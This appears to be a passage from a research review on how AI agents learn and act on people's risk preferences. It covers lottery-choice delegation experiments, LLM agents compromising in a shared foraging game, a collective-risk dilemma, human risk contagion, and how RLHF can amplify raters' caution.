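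Each set of 13 pairs contained two easy questions, in which one lottery was clearly better, and five hard ones. One hard question was a choice between a coin flip that paid $4.50 or $0.50 and a lottery that always paid between $1.60 and $2.80. The remaining six questions, which Ellis and Huang call behavioural, tested for patterns of choice that expected utility theory rules out.

### How well the agents matched people's choices

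The agent given the participant's choices matched 74% of her new ones, compared with 71% for the agent given her instructions. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found a similar gap.

| What the agent received | Match rate, Claude Opus 4.5 | Match rate, GPT-5.4 |
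|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | – |
| Her instructions | 71% | 72% |
| A description of her choices, written by the same model | 73% | 71% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% | 74% |
| Her instructions and her choices | 72% | 74% |

An agent with no information about the participant matched 65% of her choices, and seeing 13 of her choices raised this by only nine percentage points. Most of that gain came from the first few choices, and two were enough to equal the written instructions if they came from hard or behavioural questions. Easy questions reveal little about risk attitude because nearly everyone answers them the same way. They also raise the match rates, since the agent that saw choices matched 99% of the answers to them. On the other 11 questions, it matched about 70%, and the agent with instructions matched about 66%.

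A simple formula matched participants' choices about as well as the language model did. Ellis and Huang fitted an expected utility formula to each participant's first 13 choices. They assumed constant relative risk aversion, which means that multiplying all the amounts by ten leaves a person's choice unchanged. The formula matched 75% of the new choices and the language model matched 74%, which is not a significant difference. However, the language model can also take written instructions, which the formula can't.

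No method could have reached 100%, because people do not answer consistently, as Tversky and Kahneman found with their students.

### A pair of choices that expected utility cannot explain

The behavioural questions go back to the French economist Maurice Allais, who described such patterns in 1953. One pair of choices from the experiment's first part is:

- $3 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4
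- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

Many people take the certain $3 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4 in the second. Each answer seems reasonable, but no utility curve can produce both. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, an expected utility maximiser takes the certain $3 when

u(3) > 0.8 · u(4)

and takes the 25% chance of $3 when

0.25 · u(3) > 0.20 · u(4)

The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so dividing the second condition by 0.25 gives the first. She should therefore choose the $3 prize both times or the $4 prize both times. Economists call switching from one prize to the other the common-ratio effect.

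No CARA coefficient α fits both of this person's answers. Her first answer implies that α is above about 0.14 per dollar, and her second implies that it is below that value. A model that allows for errors can still be fitted, but it has to treat one of her answers as a mistake. The fitted coefficient may make both choices nearly a tie, which is little help in predicting similar ones.

Prospect theory can explain both answers because it gives extra weight to certainty. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the 80% chance has a weight of only about 0.61, which makes the gamble on $4 worth about as much as a guaranteed $2.27, well below $3. The 25% and 20% chances have much closer weights, about 0.29 and 0.26, so the larger prize makes the 20% chance of $4 worth more (about $0.87) than the 25% chance of $3 (about $0.74).

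### Why choices helped some people more

Ellis and Huang counted each participant's reversals, out of a possible four. They included reversals in the opposite direction and the common-consequence effect, a related pattern in which people change their choice when the researcher removes a chance of winning that both options share. A quarter of participants made no reversals, about half made one or two, and the rest made three or four.

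Participants who reversed more often were harder to predict from either their choices or their instructions, but the match rate fell more with instructions. Ellis and Huang estimate that Claude's match rate for someone with no reversals was about 78% with choices and 77% with instructions. For someone with four reversals, the rates were about 67% and 61%. The evidence that the gap between choices and instructions widens with more reversals was only marginally significant for Claude. It was much stronger for GPT-5.4, where the estimates imply match rates of about 72% with choices and 62% with instructions for someone with four reversals.

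A likely reason is that a record of choices shows both choices in a reversal. If a person took the certain $3 and later gambled on the $4, an agent can follow the same pattern in new pairs without a theory of it. Instructions tend to reduce the pattern to a single rule. If she writes that she likes to play it safe, the agent will probably choose the 25% chance of $3, which she doesn't want. To instruct it properly, she would have to notice that she is less cautious when both prizes are unlikely, and say so.

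Even a correctly copied pattern may not carry over to new questions. Ellis and Huang removed certainty from the second set of behavioural questions. One question offered a 95% chance of $3 or a 91% chance of $4. Under Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, these are worth about $2.31 and $2.78, so a person who had earlier preferred a certain $3 would now choose the chance of $4. An agent that had learned to choose the safer option whenever the chances were high would wrongly choose the chance of $3.

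The count of reversals is also hard to interpret, because careless answers can produce reversals too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes Allais's original thought experiment, in which one person has firm preferences, from the statistical version, in which a group picks the safer option more often in the first choice than in the second. Suppose someone follows expected utility with the kind of random error that Ellis and Huang assume in their formula, and takes the certain $3 in the first choice 80% of the time. In the second choice, the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, so she takes the 25% chance of $3 about 59% of the time. She would reverse in one direction or the other about 45% of the time, without being attracted to certainty.

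Some participants with many reversals may therefore have been erratic. That would help explain why they were hard to predict from any source, but it does not obviously explain why choices had a larger advantage for them.

### What went wrong with the instructions

Ellis and Huang argue that the instructions did worse mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. When they gave an agent a participant's instructions and asked it to predict her first 13 choices, it predicted only 70% of them correctly, even though she had made those choices just before writing the instructions and could see them on the screen as she wrote.

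They then had Claude write a description of each participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, following the instructions that participants had received. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Claude referred more often to expected value, while participants tended to write about the highest prize or the chance of winning. An agent given Claude's description matched 73% of the new choices, significantly more than when given the participant's own description and about as many as when given the 13 choices themselves.

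This is good evidence that a written text can contain what an agent needs. It is weaker evidence that people in particular have trouble writing one, since the task seems to be hard for some language models too. An agent using GPT-5.4's own descriptions matched 71% of choices, no better than with the participants' instructions, but matched 74% when given Claude's descriptions. Even Claude's descriptions recovered only 80% of the choices they were based on.

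Third, people whose instructions resembled Claude's in meaning tended to have a smaller gap between their two agents. The relationship is statistically significant, but similarity explains only about 2% of the variation in the gap.

The instructions might also have been better than their score suggests. Suppose a participant wants the lottery with the higher average payment and says so, but sometimes picks the other one because she is tired. An agent that follows her instructions perfectly loses points each time she slips, because her new choices count as the right answers. Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly because they should not give people some of the common reasons to say one thing and do another, such as wanting to look good. That makes participants' choices a reasonable standard, but people wouldn't necessarily defend every choice they made. Whether an agent should follow what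 a person says or what she does is partly an ethical question.

### When choices and instructions disagree

With Claude, the agent that had both sources matched 72% of choices, significantly fewer than the 74% matched by the agent that had choices alone. An agent with both sources should do at least as well as one with only the better source.

The agent with only instructions and the agent with only choices picked the same lottery in 74% of cases, and the agent with both nearly always agreed with them. In the other 891 cases, exactly one of the two single-source agents matched the participant's choice, because there were only two lotteries. The overall match rates imply that this was the agent with choices about 56% of the time. When Claude had both sources, it still picked the same lottery as the agent with instructions in 66% of these cases, and it matched the participant's choice in only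 52%.

When Ellis and Huang gave GPT-5.4 the same 891 cases, it sided with the choices 60% of the time and matched 59%. An agent that always followed the choices would have done slightly worse, so GPT-5.4 seems to have had some success in judging which source to follow in each case. When they used GPT-5.4 for every agent, the one with both sources did about as well as the one with choices alone.

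Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because of how their developers train them. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, which Ellis and Huang say gives priority to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI relies on human ratings of the model's answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the two models differ in many other ways.

The difference has practical consequences whatever its cause. Suppose a client tells her agent to be careful, but her past choices were bold. If the models behaved as they did here, a Claude agent would more often follow her instruction, and a GPT-5.4 agent would more often follow her record. She might never find out whether her agent was using her instruction or her record.

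### Picking the better agent

Before making their new choices, participants decided which agent should act for them. Sixty-one percent picked the one that would see their choices. This agent was strictly better for about half of all participants, the agent with instructions was better for a quarter, and the two tied for another quarter.

Overall, 64% of participants picked an agent that did at least as well as the other, but this figure includes ties. Among those for whom one agent was better, only about half picked it, no better than chance. Participants would have done better by always handing over their choices, since the agent receiving them was at least as good about three quarters of the time.

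Most people (82%) picked an agent they thought would do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. When they explained their decision, 76% mentioned what the AI could do and only 49% mentioned how well they had communicated their preferences. People may pay too little attention to the quality of their own instructions.

Much of this apparent misjudgement may be bad luck. The average gap between the agents was less than half a question, so for many people one or two answers would have decided which agent came out ahead, and nobody could have predicted that reliably. But luck on the new questions would not explain why participants who picked the agent with instructions had written less useful instructions, on average, than those who picked the other agent (p = 0.034).

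### What a match rate measures

The match rate measures how well an agent predicts one person's lottery choices from information in its prompt. The agents in this experiment roughly inferred a participant's risk attitude and acted on it for her without adopting it as their own. The model's weights did not change, so what an agent learned about one participant did not affect its choices for the next.

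Her choices could still influence other decisions within the same prompt. After reading her 13 cautious choices, an agent might also choose cautiously for her colleague, or for itself if a researcher asks it to. Ellis and Huang did not test this. Researchers could add a lottery for someone else to the end of the prompt and compare the agent's choice after reading her record with its choice after reading a bolder person's.

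An agent can achieve a good match rate without estimating a risk attitude. Several of the new questions were slightly altered versions of earlier ones, and two repeated earlier questions with all the amounts multiplied by ten. An agent could answer these by finding the most similar old question and copying the participant's answer. Copying works well if her risk attitude does not depend on the size of the stakes, but it would fail for a participant with CARA preferences and α = 0.1 per dollar. One of the repeated questions originally offered a choice between a coin flip for $4.70 or $0.80 and a gamble with a 25% chance of $3.85 and a 75% chance of $1.90. She would take the coin flip at those stakes but reject it when the amounts were ten times larger.

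The match rate also ignores the direction of errors. Suppose a person takes the riskier lottery in five of ten pairs, and two agents each match seven of her choices. One agent takes the safe option in three pairs where she gambled, so it gambles twice. The other makes two errors towards safety and one towards risk, so it gambles four times. They have the same match rate, but the first agent is much more cautious than she is. Ellis and Huang do not report whether their agents' errors leaned towards safety or risk, but it should be possible to work this out from their data because most of the pairs have a clearly safer option.

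### Learning from simulated investors

In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), Kim, Kovach and colleagues had language models learn from simulated people whose preferences the researchers knew exactly. According to Ellis and Huang's summary of the 2024 version, GPT's recommendations were consistent with expected utility and could be adjusted to match a simulated person's risk aversion. A 2026 revision used GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Claude.

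In the revised study, each simulated person divides a budget of 100 between two assets. One pays out if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, and their prices change from round to round. She values her holdings as

U = w · u(better outcome) + (1 − w) · u(worse outcome), with w = 1 / (2 + β)

Two numbers describe her caution. The first, ρ, sets how quickly the utility curve u flattens, as in ordinary risk aversion. The second, β, measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight she gives to the worse outcome. With β = 0.5, the better outcome gets a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so she buys equal amounts of both assets unless one costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other. With β = 0, she would favour the cheaper asset as soon as their prices differed. A system can therefore distinguish the two kinds of caution by watching what she buys when prices are close.

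Kim and colleagues gave each model a table of up to 125 past choices and asked for recommendations in 25 new rounds. For a simulated person with fairly typical preferences, five choices were enough to bring GPT-5's recommendations within about 5% of her ideal holdings. Another 120 choices brought them no closer, although the risk aversion implied by the recommendations moved towards the true ρ. The implied disappointment aversion, β, stayed at zero, the value for an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Claude learned both parameters across most of the range, and Gemini improved mainly for people with strong disappointment aversion.

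GPT-5 erred in different directions depending on which past choices it had seen. Without any, it recommended whatever maximised expected return, which is too risky for anyone who is risk averse. With a long record of choices by a disappointment-averse person with a low ρ, it tended to recommend nearly equal amounts of both assets across a wide range of prices. This was too cautious, because that person would have bought more of the cheaper asset once the price difference was large enough.

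The choices contained enough information to avoid these failures. Kim and colleagues gave the same records to three standard machine-learning methods, and all three kept improving as the record grew and largely recovered both numbers. But the simulated people never made mistakes, while Ellis and Huang's agents had to learn from 13 choices by real people, some of which were probably errors.

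## Pairs that share one risky decision

The agents in these lottery studies chose for a person who took no part in the decision. When two partners choose together and share the result, each has a reason to move towards the other's preference. A cautious partner who becomes bolder may be giving way without having changed her mind about risk. An observer can distinguish giving way from a change of mind only if the task makes a partner visibly lose something by giving way.

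Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* describes a game of this kind that Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs designed for pairs of people. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play the same game.

### The foraging game

A player looks for points along a row of nine locations, with a predator at the far end. The reward is the square of the location's number, so location 1 is worth 1 point and location 9 is worth 81. The danger also rises along the row. If the predator attacks, the player earns nothing and loses 10 points. Players know the rewards but have to learn the danger from experience. They face two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

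Each player plays 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each predicts where the other will go, and then both choose in private. The game moves them to the midpoint of their choices, where they share the outcome. Afterwards, each player rates how much of the credit for a reward, or the blame for an attack, belongs to her.

Okada and colleagues estimate a player's risk attitude by assuming that she values location x at

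Q(x) = V(x) · r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ

where V(x) is her current estimate of the chance that the predator will not attack there, and r(x) is the reward. A player with θ = 1 is risk neutral, one with a lower θ is risk averse and one with a higher θ is risk seeking. Suppose the predator attacks 25% of the time at location 5 and 50% of the time at location 7. The average payoffs are 16.25 and 19.5 points, so a risk-neutral player prefers location 7. With θ = 0.74, the average for the human participants when they played alone, location 5 has a value of about 6.7 and location 7 about 6.2, so the player prefers location 5. She would switch at a θ of about 0.82.

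### Why moving closer is informative

Suppose a player wants to end up at location 5 and expects her partner to choose 7. If she cares only about her own preference, she should choose 3, because the midpoint of 3 and 7 is 5. If she chose 5, they would both end up at 6, and any choice closer to 7 would take her even further from 5.

In the foraging game, a selfish player gains by moving away, so convergence is more informative than in most shared tasks. The robot arm in the experiment by Kwon and colleagues also went along with its partner's choice of tower, but it would have lost points by reaching for a different one.

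If both players were selfish, they would push each other toward opposite ends of the row. If one player chose 3, a partner who wanted the midpoint at 7 would need to choose 11, but the row ends at 9, so the partner would choose 9. The first player would then choose 1 to bring the midpoint back to 5. Deng, Garg and Mobbs call this counteracting, as opposed to compromising. A player who ignores her partner and keeps choosing her solo location does neither.

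Convergence has other possible explanations. A player whose partner pulls her forward to location 6 learns how often the predator attacks there. If attacks are rarer than she thought, she should move forward for her own sake, even if her θ hasn't changed. Some convergence could also arise by chance, because players who happened to be unusually cautious or bold in the solo rounds will tend to look more typical later. This effect should be small, since Okada and colleagues average each player's position over the last 60 solo rounds.

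### How people compromised

The human data come from 764 people in 382 pairs. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, a preprint of the human research, reports two preregistered studies, an exploratory one with 250 people and a confirmatory one with 514. Partners tended to compromise rather than counteract each other. On average, the more cautious partner moved 0.34 locations further forward than in solo rounds, and the bolder partner moved back by 0.54. Their solo positions had been about 1.7 locations apart, so they closed roughly half of the gap.

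People also earned about 1.4 points more per round in pairs than alone. The preprint reports that compromise improved the performance of risk-averse players in particular and made people more desirable as partners. A cautious player may therefore move forward partly to earn more or to keep her partner happy.

*Better together?* found a similar change in pairs choosing between a small, safe reward and a larger, risky one. Pairs took the safe reward less often than individuals did, and more often picked the option with the higher expected value. But people's preliminary choices before the joint decision did not differ significantly from the choices they had made alone, so there is no clear evidence that the individuals themselves became more willing to take risks.

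### Agents with assigned risk attitudes

All the agents in the study by Okada and colleagues ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. Without a persona, these agents were somewhat more cautious than people, and their θ values had about half the spread. Okada and colleagues therefore gave each of 800 agents an averse, neutral or risky persona. When they played alone, these agents chose average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2, respectively. The researchers then formed 100 pairs of each of four kinds: risky with risky, risky with neutral, risky with averse, and averse with neutral.

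The agents also converged, closing a little less than half of their average gap of 2.3 locations. But this time the more cautious agent moved more, going forward by about 0.67 locations while the bolder one went back by 0.36.

The payoffs are a likely reason. Agents in pairs of one averse and one risky member earned an average of 15.9 points each per round. Alone, the averse agents had averaged 7.7 and the risky agents 14.7, so the risky agents had much less to gain. Okada and colleagues also conclude that agents were more likely to compromise when it increased their rewards.

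The wording of the averse persona strengthens this explanation. It tells the agent that the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly, with no instruction to be cautious. Okada and colleagues also tried two openly cautious descriptions, but agents given either one stayed at location 1 in every round. The persona they kept produced an average θ of about 0.33, although an agent that followed it properly would have been risk neutral. When they played alone, these agents earned far less than they could have. Once a bolder partner had taken them to locations that paid better, they could have moved forward simply to follow their instructions, without giving any weight to what the partner wanted.

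### Three explanations for the same movement

Okada and colleagues fitted three models to each player's choices. All three let the player keep learning about the predators, but they differ in how the partner affects her decision.

| Model | Effect of the partner | People it fits best | Agents it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if individual | None, apart from what shared outcomes teach her about the danger | 11% | 18% |
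| Social influence | Shifts her own θ by a fixed amount | 21% | 29% |
| Other-regarding | Leaves her θ alone but adds weight to the location she expects the partner to choose | 68% | 53% |

Only the social influence model describes a change in the player's own risk attitude. In the earlier example, a player with θ = 0.74 would move from location 5 to location 7 if pairing raised her θ by 0.1. Under the other-regarding model, she would still prefer location 5 for herself but might choose 7 because she expected her partner to go there.

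The other-regarding model scores each location as

L(x) = w · O(x) + (1 − w) · Q̃(x)

Here Q̃ is the player's own valuation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and O is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the partner's expected location and falls off on either side. The social weight w is 0 if the player ignores her partner and 1 if she considers only where she expects the partner to go. If w is negative, she counteracts her partner, so the model flips the partner's expected location around her own favourite. For the player who wants 5 and expects 7, the flipped location is 3.

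The average social weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. This difference can change which location a player is most likely to choose. Suppose her own valuation is 1 at location 5, 0.95 at location 6 and 0.8 at location 7, and she expects her partner at 7. With no social weight, she is most likely to choose 5. Location 6 has the highest score (0.88) with the agents' average weight, and location 7 has the highest score (0.87) with the people's average weight.

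The weight players gave their partners varied widely, and it was zero or negative for 42% of agents and 22% of people. Among the agents, it was 0.31 when both were risky and 0.39 when an averse agent played with a neutral one, but 0.00 when a risky agent played with a neutral one and 0.12 when a risky agent played with an averse one. The agents gave their partners the least weight in the pairs that began furthest apart. The figure for two risky agents means little, because they mostly wanted the same locations. If a player and her partner both prefer 7, she will choose it whether or not she cares about the partner, so w can't be estimated from her choices.

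It is similarly hard to choose between the models when a partner always goes to location 7, because a constant pull towards 7 can look much like a constant increase in θ. The models make different predictions when the partner does something unexpected. A player who gives weight to her partner should follow, while one whose own attitude has shifted should stay where she is. The human result is also less certain than it first appeared. The other-regarding model was the better one for 90% of people in the originally released fits, but this fell to 68% when Okada and colleagues recalculated all the fits in the same way.

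Even so, most people seem to have kept their own risk attitude and made allowances for their partner. A system that learns from shared decisions can therefore misjudge them. If it observed the player with θ = 0.74 choosing location 7 and assumed that she was choosing for herself, it would estimate her θ at 0.82 or more. If she were counteracting and chose location 3, the same assumption would lead it to overestimate her caution. To avoid both errors, the system needs data on the choices she makes alone or on what she expected her partner to do.

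### Adjusting from round to round

Okada and colleagues also measured how the change in each player's choice from one round to the next depended on how far ahead of her partner she had been and on her partner's last change, because the averages do not show how the partners' choices converged.

The coefficient on distance was −0.371 for people, so someone who had chosen three locations further forward than her partner would move back by about 1.1 locations in the next round. The agents' coefficient was −0.076, so an agent in the same position would move back by only about 0.2. If two agents each closed 7.6% of the gap between them every round, the gap would still halve in about four rounds.

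When a more cautious partner stepped forward, the bolder human player tended to step back toward her, which Okada and colleagues call reciprocity. The coefficient on the partner's last step was −0.147 for people. They did not detect reciprocity in the agents, whose coefficient of −0.016 was not significantly different from zero.

The human coefficients may overstate how much people responded to each other. Suppose two players ignore each other and vary at random around fixed favourite locations. After an unusually bold choice, a player will probably choose something less bold next time, which looks like a response to being ahead of her partner. The players can also appear to reciprocate. If the partner has just jumped forward and the player is still the usual distance ahead, the player has probably made an unusually bold choice herself and will drop back. If the two players' choices varied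 equally and independently, this regression would give coefficients of about −0.67 for distance and −0.33 for the partner's last step.

Some of the difference between people and agents could therefore come from how consistently they choose. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have made the agents more predictable than people. Random variation pushes both coefficients below zero, so it can't explain why the agents' coefficients were so small. This makes the finding that agents hardly reciprocated more secure than the finding that people did, although Okada and colleagues separately report that people compromised more when their partner returned the favour.

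### Credit and blame

People took more credit for rewards than blame for attacks, by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 (all the partner's responsibility) to 1 (all their own), even though the game showed them both choices. The bias came mainly from whoever had made the safer choice in a round. That person claimed 47% of the credit after a reward but accepted only 30% of the blame after an attack. Deng speculates that cautious players believe they kept the pair safe when things go well.

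People with a stronger bias also tended to compromise less. The correlation between bias and social weight was −0.25, which fell to −0.13 once Okada and colleagues accounted for how far apart the partners were. The link is real but weak, and the direction of causation is unclear. Blaming a partner may lead someone to refuse to compromise, or refusing may lead her to look for reasons to blame the partner. Caltech reports that pairs with strong biases can end up in a cycle of counteracting each other.

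Blame can also give a bold player a reason to choose more cautiously. *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* mentions a proposal that people decide differently for others because they feel responsible for the outcome or expect blame if it is bad. In the foraging game, people who had made the riskier choice accepted 62% of the blame for an attack, and the preprint found that compromising reduced a player's responsibility. This may be one reason the bolder partner compromised more in human pairs. A system observing such a player would record more cautious choices, although she might take the same risks as before if nobody could blame her.

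The agents showed a smaller bias of 0.031 and, unlike people's, it came from the partner that had made the riskier choice. These agents claimed 66% of the credit and accepted 57% of the blame, while those that had made the safer choice divided credit and blame almost identically. The agents' bias correlated weakly with social weight (−0.15), and hardly at all after the adjustment for distance (−0.04). Okada and colleagues conclude that an agent's account of who was responsible is a poor guide to how it will behave. That may be right, but the agents' ratings varied little, which would weaken any correlation. They split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds and used only about two of the five possible ratings, compared with four for people.

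The difference after failures fits earlier work. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to assign responsibility to collaborators in a joint task. People judge by how hard each collaborator tried and could have tried, whereas the models judged mostly by how much force each had applied. Their judgments differed from people's mainly when the collaboration had failed.

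### Cooperating without responding to the risk

Okada and colleagues tested a single, older model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in the collective-risk dilemma, a different game of shared risk that researchers introduced to study cooperation on climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p. An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal when p is 0.5, so a risk-neutral group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units when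 it is higher.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. In the basic version, all six players were copies of one model, and the risk ranged from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Average contribution at 10% and 90% risk | Contribution at zero risk | At zero risk, when told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
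| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Strong risk aversion could explain a flat response to positive risks, since a player who cannot bear any chance of ending up with nothing would pay 20 units to remove a 10% risk as readily as a 90% one. But it cannot explain why four of the five models contributed at zero risk, where contributing only loses money. Three of those four cut their contributions sharply when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered, so they may have originally treated the task as cooperative. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at 10% risk (7.7 units)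 to a full share at 90%.

When asked separately whether contributing or holding back would pay more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. An observer who inferred their risk attitudes from their play alone might mistake a habit of splitting costs equally for extreme caution.

The models did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players who always contributed the same amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much four of the models gave. Risk, alone or combined with partner type, explained at most 5%. But the models often responded poorly, playing perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners. In all 186, the best strategy was to pay an equal share. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying after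 the pool was certain to succeed or fail, though arithmetic errors may partly explain this because the prompt did not show the running total.

Behavior that works among identical players can fail in mixed groups. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game. When one copy of Qwen replaced a copy of Gemini, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the Gemini copies had left no margin for a missed contribution.

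These results are a reason to interpret the foraging study carefully, because agents can reach a cooperative outcome by following a simple rule that can't be inferred from an average. The foraging agents did respond to risk, however. Even without a persona, they chose an average location of 5.0 against the less dangerous predator and 3.5 against the more dangerous one. This may be because they learned the danger from attacks they had experienced, while the players in the collective-risk game were given a probability and a target that divides evenly by six.

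### When a change outlasts the partnership

Solo rounds played after the paired ones could show whether a player was compromising or had adopted her partner's attitude to risk. If the player with θ = 0.74 chose location 7 only for her partner's sake, she should go back to 5 when she plays alone again, but if she has adopted her partner's attitude, she should stay at 7. The solo rounds in the foraging game come before the paired ones, so they provide a baseline but can't distinguish between these explanations.

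For the language models, no change could outlast the prompt, which held each agent's persona and a complete record of earlier rounds.

The closest evidence from people comes from studies of risk contagion, in which participants choose for themselves before and after watching someone else choose. The other person has no stake in the participant's choices, so the two don't have to compromise. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) had 40 participants choose between keeping part of a sum for certain and gambling on keeping all of it. After choosing alone, participants alternated between making their own choices, watching another person's and predicting what that person would do. They did this once with a risk-averse person and once with a risk-seeking one, and chose alone again before the second.

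The researchers told participants that they were watching real people's choices, but a formula generated them. To value a gamble, it multiplied the probability of winning by the amount raised to the power α, with α = 0.68 for the risk-averse person and 1.87 for the risk-seeking one. For an even chance of keeping 40 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is about 14 for the risk-averse person and about 28 for the risk-seeking one.

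Participants' risk attitudes moved towards those of both the risk-averse and the risk-seeking person, but the risk-averse person influenced them more, relative to the distance between their own attitude and the one they observed. The further a participant's α was from that of the risk-averse person, the more it shifted, with a slope of 0.453. For the risk-seeking person, the slope was 0.068, which was not significantly different from zero. Pan and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they counted how often participants gambled, so it does not depend on the formula. They also replicated it in a preregistered study with 61 people, using choices that real participants had made.

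In a separate experiment with 56 people, the odds of some gambles were partly hidden. Participants' attitudes to unknown odds also moved towards those of the people they watched, but this shift did not differ reliably between cautious and bold examples.

Participants who predicted the other person's choices more accurately did not shift significantly more, so the shift was not simply a side effect of learning to predict. People too can infer a risk attitude without adopting it to the same degree. Participants are also unlikely to have confused their own choices with their predictions, because in the replication they correctly identified which kind of task they had just done 99.4% of the time.

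This comes much closer to adoption than anything in the foraging game, but it does not show that the change lasts. Participants made their "after" choices in the same session, between blocks in which they were still watching the other person. Pan and colleagues used the solo session before participants watched the second person as a new baseline. Comparing that session with the first one would better test whether the first person's influence had lasted, and adding another session days later would be better still.

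In both studies, people moved more readily towards caution than away from it. The bolder partner compromised more in the foraging pairs, and the cautious example influenced people more in the contagion experiment. The reasons may differ, since nobody in the contagion experiment could blame a participant for a bad result.

### Pairing a person with an agent

Okada and colleagues compared pairs of agents with pairs of people, so their results do not show what happens when a person and an agent share a decision. Huynh and colleagues cite a related earlier experiment in which people who delegated their contributions in the collective-risk game to artificial agents reached the target more often. Those people handed over the decision instead of negotiating it round by round.

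In a mixed pair, if the person adjusted as much as people do with each other and the agent adjusted as little as the Llama agents did, the person would make about 83% of the total adjustment in each round. The true figure could be lower, since the human coefficient may partly reflect random variation. The person might also stop adjusting if she noticed that the agent was adjusting much less. But if she continued, the agent's persona would largely determine how much risk the pair took, and a system that learned from her choices in the pair would partly relearn its own risk attitude.

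An experiment could test this by having people play alone, then with an agent, then alone again. The agent would need to be cautious for some participants and bold for others, to separate its influence from the effect of practice. The first two stages would show how much the person and the agent each adjusted to the other, and the last would show whether the person's own attitude to risk had changed or she had only accommodated the agent while they played together.

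## Training a language model on human risk choices and ratings

A developer who wants a language model to keep a risk attitude beyond a single prompt has to change the model's weights. Many developers may already change a model's risk attitude unintentionally when they ask people to compare its answers and train it to give more of the kind they prefer. One answer is often more cautious than the other, so the raters' preferences can change how cautious the model is.

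### How ratings become a standing attitude

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to score answers according to those preferences. Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour.

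The standard formula for fitting the scores is the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues with two options. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. If raters prefer the cautious answer 70% of the time, its score must be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The last stage then maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and KL measures how far apart their answers are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. (Earlier formulas used the same letter for other things.) When there are only two possible answers, the best solution is

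odds of the cautious answer after training = odds before × exp(0.85/β)

| Cautious answers before training | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it reproduces the raters' 70% preference for the cautious one when the penalty β is 1. A weaker penalty makes the model exaggerate their caution, and a stronger one makes the model understate it. Even if only 55% of comparisons favour the cautious answer, a model with β = 0.1 gives it 88% of the time. A model that was already cautious before training ends up more cautious than its raters even at β = 1. These figures assume that the reward model fits the ratings exactly and that training finds the best solution, which real training only approximates.

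The exaggeration is most serious when raters differ. Suppose 70% of them have a CARA coefficient of 0.02 per dollar and the rest have 0.005. The cautious group values a coin flip on $100 at about $28, and the bolder group at about $44. For any sure amount in between, 70% of raters prefer the sure money. A model trained with β = 0.1 will almost always choose the sure money too, so it treats the flip as worth about $28, as the cautious group does. The average over all raters is about $33, but the bolder 30% have no visible effect on the model.

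Ratings are also a poor measure of the raters' own risk attitudes. A rater compares two pieces of text and loses nothing if the advice turns out badly. She may prefer the cautious answer because it sounds more responsible or is better written. The reward model gives that answer a higher score whatever her reason.

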